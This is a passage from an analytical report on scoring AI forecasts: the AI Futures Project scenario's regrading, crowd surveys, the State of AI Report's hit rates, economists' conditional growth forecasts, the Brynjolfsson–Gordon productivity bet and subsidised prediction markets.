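Eleven days later, Naam (2026) reached nearly the opposite verdict in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared the length of the tasks the scenario expected AI to complete 80% of the time with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The scenario's tasks were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. Both findings could be true, since AI could speed up research by doing many short tasks well while still failing at long, messy ones. But whether the scenario looks ahead or behind depends on which trend the reader thinks matters most.

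The AI Futures Project has followed its own fourth step by revising its forecasts in both directions. Its forecasters moved their expected dates later during 2025, then Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved them earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

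### Choices that move the grade

The scenario's predictions were fixed in April 2025, but many of the choices about how to grade them came later. Changing only the type of average moved the February grade from about 65% to as much as 84%. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, so a plain average gives that subject almost half the weight. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have needed to average only 53% to produce the reported mean of 75%.

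Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the categories instead because they consider computing power less informative than direct signs of what AI can do. That seems sensible, and it gave them the less flattering result. But they explained the choice in the same post as the grades, so readers have to take their motives on trust. They could have avoided this by publishing the weights with the scenario.

A second problem arose because the forecasters had drawn a graph incorrectly. METR's estimates of the task lengths that AI can manage were rising at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the graph they had shared. AI progress was therefore either roughly on schedule or about a third slower than forecast, depending on which path is used. Lifland and Kokotajlo report both figures. Under the usual rule that nobody may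 edit a registered forecast, the published graph should count, even though the other path better reflects what the forecasters meant.

A forecast can also start from a wrong estimate of the present. One trend in the scenario is "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and that uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Kokotajlo replied that the figure was low mainly because the forecasters had overestimated uplift at the start. They had published before METR's experiment found that experienced developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI.

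As an invented example, suppose the scenario has uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.5, but better evidence later shows that it rose from 1.1 to 1.3. Uplift grew by 0.2, as predicted, but measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.3, it made no progress. Kokotajlo is right that a low grade here does not mean slow growth. Overestimating the starting point is still a real error, because a trend that starts lower and rises at the predicted rate will reach every later milestone late.

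The August regrading also changed the set of predictions. Lifland and colleagues dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, saying they were old. The benchmark predictions included SWE-bench Verified, which had gone badly, while computing power had been mostly on pace, so the changes did not all push the grade in the same direction. Still, part of the rise from 65% to 75% may come from grading a different set of predictions.

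When readers discussed the regrading, one of the authors suggested that they perhaps should have excluded the measure of public attention, because public attention does not affect how fast AI improves. Excluding it would have raised the estimated pace. A reader accepted the argument but wanted the prediction graded separately, and trusted the survey more than the authors' impression that people were talking about AI more. Separate grading seems better, because trial registries are meant to prevent researchers from dropping a measure after a disappointing result.

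A single multiplier also assumes that the different trends are moving at roughly the same pace relative to the forecast. If revenue is ahead, uplift is far behind and public attention isn't changing, their average may not describe the speed of anything in particular. The third step allows forecasters to conclude that events no longer follow the predicted path at all, but the method gives no rule for when to conclude this.

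### A crowd's forecasts for the same year

Comparing the scenario with other people's forecasts helps show which of its errors were unusual. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results. The organisers recruited participants mainly through social media and a newsletter, and the group was far from typical. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

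The last column below is the share of the predicted rise that occurred, calculated in the same way as the 19% above.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
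| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The survey's participants and the scenario both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, so the scenario's poor grade there partly reflects a result that surprised many people. Both also overestimated how much the public would notice AI. The scenario did much better on revenue. Its forecast for OpenAI was off by about 10%, whereas the median participant predicted about half the actual total for the three companies. Part of the participants' error came from an outdated starting figure that the organisers had supplied. But Epoch AI calculates that participants who tripled the correct figure of $6.4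 billion would still have predicted only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for AI acting autonomously. All three ratings rose, so the medians' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. A fourth question, about AI's ability to persuade people, could not be graded because OpenAI removed that category during the year, which is a risk for any forecast that relies on a company's own ratings.

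On 17 January 2026, the AI Futures Project invited people to take part in a successor survey covering benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion in 2026. Its questions run to the end of the year, so there are no final results yet. The survey should help with one gap in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo had registered no predictions for the benchmarks they now consider most important, except the length of programming tasks, because the others did not exist in April 2025.

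### Eight years of yearly predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research, business and politics, ends each edition with up to ten predictions for the next 12 months and marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss in the following edition. State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

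| Edition | Hits | Partials | Misses | Full hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |

A breakdown by topic covers 57 of the 59 predictions made up to 2024. With half credit, the report scored 75% on industry, 67% on policy, biology, safety and media, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on geopolitics and investment. The report concludes that it predicts technology companies better than governments and dealmakers. That may be true, but it made only four predictions each on geopolitics and investment, so changing one miss to a hit would raise either score by 25 percentage points.

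Many of the failed predictions were too early. In 2018, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It did not, but chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. Yes-or-no grading counts a prediction that comes true three years after its deadline as wrong, while a pace multiplier would count it as slow progress in the expected direction. The multiplier preserves more information, but it also makes it easier to excuse a forecaster who keeps predicting things that have yet to happen.

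A hit rate cannot show calibration unless the forecaster also stated probabilities. Suppose two people each make 69 predictions and each get 33 right. The first gave every prediction a 48% chance and was almost perfectly calibrated, while the second gave every prediction a 90% chance and was badly overconfident. Their Brier scores are about 0.25 and 0.43. The State of AI Report gives no probabilities, so readers cannot tell how well calibrated its predictions are.

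The hit rate doesn't show skill unless readers know how hard the predictions were. The report argues that most of its predictions concern unlikely events, which would make a 48% hit rate impressive. Some clearly did. Others amounted to predicting little change: that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, that global AI governance would make limited progress, and that Nvidia's challengers would fail to weaken its position. All four were hits. Giving each prediction a probability from a simple baseline would show how much credit the hits deserve.

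Forecasters can add ranges to their predictions with little effort. Benjamin Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, publishes ranges with his. By October 2026, he counted three forecasts as within range and two as misses, both because he had predicted slower progress than occurred. He had predicted, for example, that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 94% in September. Five forecasts are too few to show whether his ranges are well calibrated, and some of the deadlines had not yet arrived, but several more years of grading forecasts this way would show it.

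### Marking one's own work

Forecasters who grade themselves have an interest in the result. The State of AI Report admits this and tells readers to be suspicious of the predictions it grades as partly correct. It defends its grading by publishing a reason for every verdict, so anyone can disagree. Lifland and Kokotajlo likewise published a spreadsheet of their estimates.

Readers can check the verdicts against the published reasons, and some verdicts fail that check. In 2021, the State of AI Report predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best existing one with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), counts this as a hit because a Google model "almost matched" the leader, at 89.53% against 90.88%. But that model scored below the leader and had about a fifth of the parameters,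 so the prediction failed both conditions. Another hit predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of a major American chart or one of Spotify's lists of hits. The evidence includes a song that reached number 27 in Germany, which is neither a top-ten position nor on an American chart.

A third prediction marked as a hit was that a large AI company would buy a maker of specialised chips. According to the scorecard, the following year's edition widened the wording to "acquires or builds", although the report's rules forbid editing a prediction after publication. If all three hits were marked as misses, the strict hit rate would fall from 48% to about 43%, so lenient marking matters here but doesn't change the record much.

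Partial credit leaves more to the grader's judgment. In the 2025 edition, five of the ten predictions received partial credit, so the score could be anywhere from 20% to 70% depending on what a partial is worth. One of the five, that opposition to data centres would sway American elections in November 2026, was graded before the elections took place. An earlier prediction, of an official investigation into a media company that used generative AI, received partial credit with only the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time." A prediction with several conditions would be easier to score if the forecaster split it into separate questions, each with its own probability.

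Vague wording is a bigger problem for scenarios, because a story needs sentences that nobody would write as a forecasting question. In comments on the February grading, readers of the AI Futures Project asked what "frequently" meant in the scenario's description of how often companies would update their models. One had understood it to mean daily or weekly learning. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario does not describe that until early 2027, which rules out that reading but leaves "frequently" undefined. Another reader objected to the verdict that AI's ability to help with biological weapons was on track. That verdict was based on OpenAI and Anthropic having raised their precautions, but Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stronger ones.

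Some qualitative predictions were also too easy. The scenario said that OpenBrain would have a written specification of how its AI should behave, but Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged that real companies already had these when they published it. Including such items makes "most qualitative predictions are on pace" sound more impressive than it should. One of the State of AI Report's newest predictions is too vague. It reads, in full, "AGI 2027", so the grader will have to decide what would count.

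Even forecasters who publish their misses may talk more about their hits. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, praised Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" from 2021 to 2025 and credited the scenario with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026. He did not mention the slower overall pace, which the project had published five months earlier. Omissions can also be accidental. A reader of the February post noticed that AI companies were releasing their best models soon after building them, though the scenario had seemed to imply a gap of several months. According to the reply, the reader was right and the authors had forgotten to mention the difference.

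## The case for forecasts that depend on how capable AI becomes

Suppose an economist predicts that AI will push US growth to 5% a year, and growth turns out to be 2.5%. AI may have become less capable than the economist expected, or it may have become as capable as expected but done less for the economy. The forecast combines a guess about AI's capabilities with a guess about their economic effect, so we can't tell from the miss which one was wrong.

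Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that most predictions about AI and growth have this problem. Their remedy is to ask for the guesses separately. Each forecaster gives a probability for several levels of AI capability, then a conditional forecast for each level, meaning a forecast of growth on the assumption that AI reaches it. An overall forecast should be the average of the conditional ones, weighted by probability:

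Expected growth = P(slow) × growth if slow + P(moderate) × growth if moderate + P(rapid) × growth if rapid

If AI progresses rapidly but economic growth stays ordinary, people who predicted that rapid progress would cause a boom were wrong about economics, whether or not they expected the progress itself.

### How the survey worked

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. It used three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030, much like the ones in LEAP:

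- **Slow:** AI can write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, cuts years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

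The scenarios specify what AI can do but not how widely people use it. A capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

Karger and colleagues checked whether each person's answers fitted together. Somebody who expects 2% growth in every scenario, for example, can't also expect 3% overall. They invited people with inconsistent answers to revise them, which changed the overall results little. The economists' average probabilities and median growth forecasts for 2030 do fit together:

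0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%

The median overall forecast was also 2.5%, although medians don't have to add up this way.

The sample is the survey's main weakness. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts. About 3% (147) finished, and 26 of those were excluded because they did not meet the criteria. The 69 remaining economists were younger, less experienced, less cited, more male and more European than those invited. Only 35% were in North America, though all were forecasting the US economy. Two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates, so *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, is generous in calling them "leading economists". When Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and continent, some long-range employment forecasts became noticeably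 more extreme, but most other results stayed about the same. As with LEAP, reweighting can't correct for an unusual willingness to take part.

The experts earned $100 an hour, with extra prizes for the best written explanations. Unlike LEAP's panelists, they were not paid for accuracy.

### What the economists expected

The average economist gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters expected somewhat slower progress, giving the slow scenario 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%. The public gave the rapid scenario 18.1%, the highest of any group.

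The table gives the economists' median forecasts. Brackets show the median 10% and 90% values where available. Growth rates are averages over the five years before the date.

| Measure | Starting point | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| Total factor productivity growth a year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
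| Share of adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 61.0% (57.3–65.0) | about 59% (54.7–62.3) | 58.3% | 55.0% (45.5–61.0) |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The economists thought substantial AI progress more likely than not, but still expected growth close to its recent rate. Their explanations were mostly about delay. Several noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to produce any visible gain in productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Even so, their 2.5% forecast is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for comparison.

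In the rapid scenario, where machines outdo people at most tasks, growth of 3.5% a year compounds to a US economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050, against $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast. That rate is within historical experience, since growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973. AI experts expected more, with a median of 5.3% in 2050 under rapid progress and a range of 2.3% to 9.3%. No group's median was close to 30%, the figure in some models of explosive growth.

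Conditional forecasts also let researchers estimate how much of a change forecasters attribute to AI. Economists expected labour force participation, currently 62%, to fall by 7 percentage points by 2050 under rapid AI progress and by 2.8 points under slow progress. Among about 270 million adults, the 4.2-point difference is 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million jobs. They treat the slow scenario as a stand-in for a world with little disruption from AI, but warn that a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the difference is not a clean estimate of AI's effect.

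### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham collected published growth forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, sceptics and enthusiasts would make similar forecasts if they agreed on how capable AI will be. Karger and colleagues split up the variance of economists' forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion.

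Their method works like a lottery. Draw a scenario according to the economists' probabilities, then an economist, then a growth rate from the distribution that economist gave for that scenario. Many draws produce a spread of growth rates, and its variance has four sources. These are the shares for GDP growth in 2030:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
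| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists being very unsure, rather than from disagreement among them. Disagreement about economic effects accounts for more than fifty times as much of the variance as disagreement about AI progress. For labour force participation in 2050, the shares are 39.7% and 0.2%.

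The last two rows together account for about 5.2% of the variance, and nearly all of that is economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a claim that wrongly attributes the 5.2% to disagreement about AI capabilities.

The 0.3% is so small partly because of how the calculation works:

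Variance from disagreement about AI progress = (difference in expected growth between scenarios)² × variance of the economists' probabilities

People who think rapid AI progress would barely change growth can disagree widely about its probability and still make similar overall growth forecasts. Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. In this example, disagreement about AI progress accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about economic effects for only 3%. The method can therefore produce Cunningham's answer, that disagreement about AI progress matters more.

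In the real survey, the published shares imply that economists expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If everything else stayed the same, they would have to expect it to add about seven points for disagreement about AI progress to matter as much as disagreement about its effects. Some models in Cunningham's collection produce larger effects. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who publish forecasts while Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed, few of whom expect explosive growth under any scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme views.

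The researchers had asked for ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagreed a lot about how likely the slow scenario was: a quarter gave it less than a 17% chance, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. Merging the scenarios counts that disagreement as economic. But even if the economists' views on slow versus moderate had been spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the 0.6-point difference in growth between the two scenarios would account for only about 1.3% of the variance.

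Timing is a more serious problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the 2030 growth figure covers the five years from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030. An economist could expect a boom as soon as AI surpasses people at most tasks and still give a modest answer, because the boom would come too late to count. The next growth figure covers 2045 to 2049. By then AI will have had another 15 years or more to develop, which the scenarios don't describe. Two economists who give different growth forecasts for the late 2040s may disagree only about AI in the 2030s, but the survey's calculation would count this as disagreement about economics.

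Karger and colleagues also caution that respondents may have pictured different things when they read "rapid", since each scenario bundles research, coding, robotics and more. The researchers think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, towards faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

A shorter version of the survey, which LEAP ran in February 2026, is only weak evidence for them. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but still expected growth of 2.5%. However, if rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability by ten points should raise the forecast by only 0.1 points, which would be hard to detect in a survey of this size.

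The finding about 2030 therefore holds for these economists and this five-year average, but the finding about 2050 is much weaker. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a more mixed explanation for the range of published forecasts, tracing it to disagreements about which tasks AI can do, how quickly institutions will let people use it, and whether AI can automate research itself. Only the disagreement about institutions is purely about economics.

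### What the models project

Economists also make projections with models, but these are hard to compare because they cover different quantities and periods. Daron Acemoglu's figure of 0.71% is for total factor productivity growth over ten years, while the 18% in a scenario by Anton Korinek is for output growth in a single year. AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold difference between them. On an annual basis the difference is about 250-fold, though that still compares productivity with output.

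Acemoglu's estimate shows how such a model works. According to Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the US economy and that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks. Labour costs on those tasks fall by 27%, and since labour is only part of the cost of production, the gain in total factor productivity is about 0.7%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but read the evidence on each input differently. Their median estimate was 0.68 points every year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's. They also compared AI with electricity and with computers, which gave 0.8 to 1.3 points. (Karger and colleagues report their overall range as 0.5 to 1.3 points, while Cunningham gives 0.68 to 1.3.)

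Cunningham's list also covers projections by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Models in which AI replaces most human labour are at the other extreme. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine counterarguments and calls such growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but says that high confidence is unwarranted. Epoch AI's GATE model also produces growth of this size. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) presents that model as a bridge between economists and AI practitioners. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues,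 2026) covers most of the range with one model and three sets of assumptions.

| Projection | Measure | Horizon | Size | Stated so that it could be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, median economist | US GDP growth | Average, 2025–2029 | 2.5% a year; 3.3% if AI progress is rapid | Yes for 2.5%; for 3.3%, only if the rapid scenario happens |
| Acemoglu | AI's addition to US total factor productivity | Ten years | At most 0.71% in total | No: nobody publishes AI's contribution |
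| Penn Wharton | AI's addition to US productivity and GDP | 2035 and 2075 | 1.5% and 3.7% in total | No: exact dates, but the comparison is with an economy without AI |
| OECD, 2024 | AI's addition to US total factor productivity growth | Ten years | 0.25–0.6 points a year | No, for the same reason |
| Aghion and Bunel | AI's addition to productivity growth | Ten years from 2024 | 0.68–1.3 points a year | No, for the same reason |
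| Korinek and colleagues | US GDP growth | 2030 | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year | No: a published measure, but no probabilities |
| Korinek and Suh | Output growth | If AI automates all work within 20 years | About 18% a year | Only if that automation happens |
| GATE | Growth in gross world product | 2035 | 30% a year | The number could be, but its developers do not offer it as a forecast |
| Davidson | Growth in gross world product | By 2100 | More than 30% a year | Yes, but a "no" could take until 2100 |

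The cautious projections are the hardest to check. They describe what AI adds compared with a world without it, which nobody can observe. An addition of 0.07 points a year is also smaller than ordinary revisions to the data. Growth of 30% would be obvious, but the people who build explosive-growth models often don't predict it. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, as saying he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them".

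Their extreme scenario also shows that a five-year average can obscure a late acceleration. Growth reaches 15.4% a year in 2030 but averages only about 7% from 2024, because nearly all of the acceleration comes after 2027. A forecaster who expected exactly this path would look far less radical in a survey that asked for average growth.

Modellers could make their work easier to check by registering the inputs to their models. Acemoglu's 23% figure, for example, is a claim about what companies will find profitable within ten years. Researchers could test it with surveys and case studies long before anyone could detect a 0.71% gain in the productivity statistics.

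### Scoring forecasts for scenarios that never happen

Only one of the three scenarios can best match 2030, so most of the conditional forecasts will never be scored. By the economists' own estimate, there is an 86% chance that their forecasts for rapid progress will go unscored. Those forecasts are the survey's most newsworthy, and getting them wrong carries the least risk to a forecaster's reputation. Prizes for accuracy would help only a little, because an economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance would expect that forecast to be eligible for a prize only about one time in seven.

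Coherence checks constrain conditional forecasts somewhat, because the forecasts must average, weighted by each scenario's probability, to an overall forecast that can be scored. But the constraint is weak for unlikely scenarios. If an economist raises the overall forecast by 0.1 points and leaves the forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios unchanged, the forecast for a scenario with a 14% chance can rise by 0.7 points, from 3.3% to 4.0%. Nobody could tell from the overall result which of those two forecasts was better.

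Karger and colleagues argue that these forecasts are still worth asking for because the rapid scenario matters most for policy. Economists were much less certain about growth, inequality and employment in that scenario, and a 14% chance of it happening is too large for governments to ignore. That is a good reason to collect the forecasts, but it doesn't make them more trustworthy.

Somebody also has to decide which scenario happened. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to predict the judgement of an expert panel, which raises the same difficulties that LEAP had with panel votes. Another difficulty is that the panel will probably have seen the economic data. If growth has stayed at 2.5%, some members may conclude that AI can't have surpassed people at most tasks, and vote for "moderate". The panel's judgement of AI's capabilities would then depend partly on the outcome the forecasters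 were trying to predict. A published measure, such as METR's estimate of the length of task that AI can complete, would avoid this if the survey set a threshold in advance. But METR's measure would cover only software, leaving out robots, scientific research and most other work.

Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked for another 24 years. Acemoglu (2024) argues that nobody can reliably forecast AI's abilities two or three decades ahead. Acemoglu considers the next decade easier to forecast, because most of the economic effects in that period must come from existing technologies and improvements to them. The economists surveyed seem to share some of this doubt about the long term, since their range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress runs from 1% to 7%. But many of them also believe that a new technology takes decades to raise productivity. If they are right, a survey that stopped at 2030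 would miss most of the effects they expect from AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to track whose predictions were most accurate, and whether AI experts did better than economists at predicting the US economy in 2030. It can do this with the overall forecasts, which can be checked against official statistics whichever scenario happens. Some forecasts can be checked sooner, because respondents also predicted US growth and productivity for the year to the fourth quarter of 2026, and the chance that the government would adopt each of six policies by the end of that year. The median economist gave a universal basic income a less than 1% chance, and a "Manhattan Project" for AI, with federal spending of 0.4% of GDP a year, a 15% chance.

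## The case for bets and prediction markets

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed earned $100 an hour regardless of what they predicted about growth. Supporters of bets think people forecast more carefully when a mistake has consequences for them, even if only some embarrassment and the loss of a few hundred dollars.

A bet also needs an opponent. Forecasters who grade their own predictions can choose a threshold that growth is almost certain to pass, or wording that is open to argument later. Anyone asked to bet against the prediction will refuse the easy threshold and has good reason to object to the loose wording. An accepted bet is therefore a public record that somebody thought the prediction could well be wrong, and that both sides agreed beforehand how to settle it.

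An even-money bet reveals less about confidence than a registered probability does, though, because someone might take the bet whether they think their chance of winning is 51% or 99%.

### Brynjolfsson against Gordon

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, expects AI to raise productivity substantially. His research found that customer service agents became as much as 34% more productive when they used a language model. Robert Gordon, another economist, thinks the slow growth of recent decades may be permanent. The two registered a bet on Long Bets, a website for public predictions. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* quotes the terms, under which Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in the US private nonfarm business sector grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year between the first quarter of 2020 and the last quarter of 2029.

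The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts average growth in the nonfarm business sector at 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. That covers six and three-quarter years of the decade and leaves three and a quarter. The growth that would bring the ten-year average to exactly 1.8% is:

(1.018¹⁰ / 1.023⁶·⁷⁵)^(1/3.25) − 1 = 0.8% a year

Brynjolfsson wins if growth stays above roughly 0.8% a year, and Gordon wins if it falls below that. Gordon could still win, because growth has been that low recently. Traders Union's *Ernie Tedeschi* reports the economist's calculation that it averaged only 0.4% over the three years to the third quarter of 2023. But Gordon needs a drop of 1.5 percentage points, which would be unusual. *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth*, from the Washington think tank EPI, tested how well growth over the past five years predicts growth over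 the next five and found an average error of about 0.9 points, although three-year averages vary more than five-year ones.

Even these terms are ambiguous. The bet is worded in quarters, but the official series for *private* nonfarm business is annual, as FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* shows. The quarterly series used above also includes government enterprises, so the two could differ slightly. It is also unclear whether growth is measured from the level at the end of 2019 or the level in the first quarter of 2020. If productivity was flat in that quarter, the later start would lower the growth Brynjolfsson needs to about 0.6%. These ambiguities matter only if the result is close, which is when people usually argue about wording.

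Brynjolfsson is ahead, but in an article for the *Financial Times* he did not yet claim victory. In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), he described the $400 wager as "more of a reputational bet". Gordon has conceded that the pandemic would help productivity a little by speeding up the move to digital work, so Brynjolfsson could win for reasons unrelated to AI.

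The bet's main limitation is that it doesn't mention AI. A win for Brynjolfsson would show that productivity grew faster than Gordon expected, but not whether AI was the reason. The productivity economist Syverson (2026) wrote in August that case studies had convincingly shown gains in particular businesses, but that nobody yet knew whether AI had raised productivity across the economy.

Metaculus' *will the annual rate of US labor productivity growth* (2020), another question taken from Long Bets, asked whether growth in 2025 would be 2% or more. When the question closed at the start of 2025, the 38 forecasters on the website, where people forecast for points, gave this a 42% chance. Tedeschi's figure for 2025 is 2.8%, which would make the answer yes and give the crowd a Brier score of 0.34, worse than if it had said 50%. This question, too, is about productivity, and AI is only one possible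 cause of its growth.

### How a contract on jobs would work

Prediction markets let many people bet by trading contracts. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents suggests that traders see about a 40% chance. Suppose a contract pays out if official figures for 2029 show fewer than a million Americans working as bookkeepers (an invented threshold). Someone who thinks the chance is 55% can buy at 40 cents and expect to gain 15 cents a contract. Such purchases push the price up until buyers no longer think it's a bargain. Contracts at several thresholds, such as 900,000, one million and 1.1 million, would amount to a quantile forecast.

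*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a 2026 proposal, suggests contracts like this on employment and wages one, two and five years ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already publishes yearly estimates for about 830 occupations, which could be used to settle the contracts. A student choosing a degree could look up which occupations traders expect to shrink, and a government could check whether the jobs it is retraining people for are likely to exist.

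The proposal sets four tests for a good contract. Anyone must be able to verify the outcome, which rules out asking whether AI "caused" something. The data must continue to be published in the same form until the contract ends. The quantity must be too big for a trader to manipulate. Someone with a few million dollars might distort the sales of one product, but not national employment in a major occupation. And enough people must care about the question to trade on it.

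Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, and Ezra Karger have begun to plan such markets. On Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, they asked for $250,000 for a four-month pilot. They would write contracts on labour-market outcomes, AI capabilities, and the adoption of AI or its effects on the economy. Each contract would have a main data source, a fallback in case an agency stops publishing a series, and rules for revisions, cancellations and unusual cases. The pilot money wouldn't subsidise any trading. They estimate that the full project would cost around $10 million.

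They want a subsidy because a new market has a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody wants to trade where there are few other traders, so the price never becomes informative. A sponsor can pay people to post offers to buy and sell, or can fund an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, a well-known design by the economist Robin Hanson, a trader who moves the market's probability from *p* to *q* makes a profit or loss of:

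*b* × ln(*q* / *p*) if the event happens, and *b* × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)) if it doesn't

This is the log score from the start of the report turned into money: traders earn the amount by which they improve the market's score. If the sponsor sets *b* at $10,000, someone who moves the probability from 50% to 70% gains $3,365 if the event happens and loses $5,108 if it doesn't. A trader who believes the probability is 70% expects to make about $820, which limits how much research the trade can pay for. The sponsor of a market that opens at 50% can lose at most *b* × ln 2, or $6,931. Raising *b* would pay for more research but cost the sponsor more. The pilot is meant to show how large the subsidy would have to be, which nobody knows yet.

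### What people trade now

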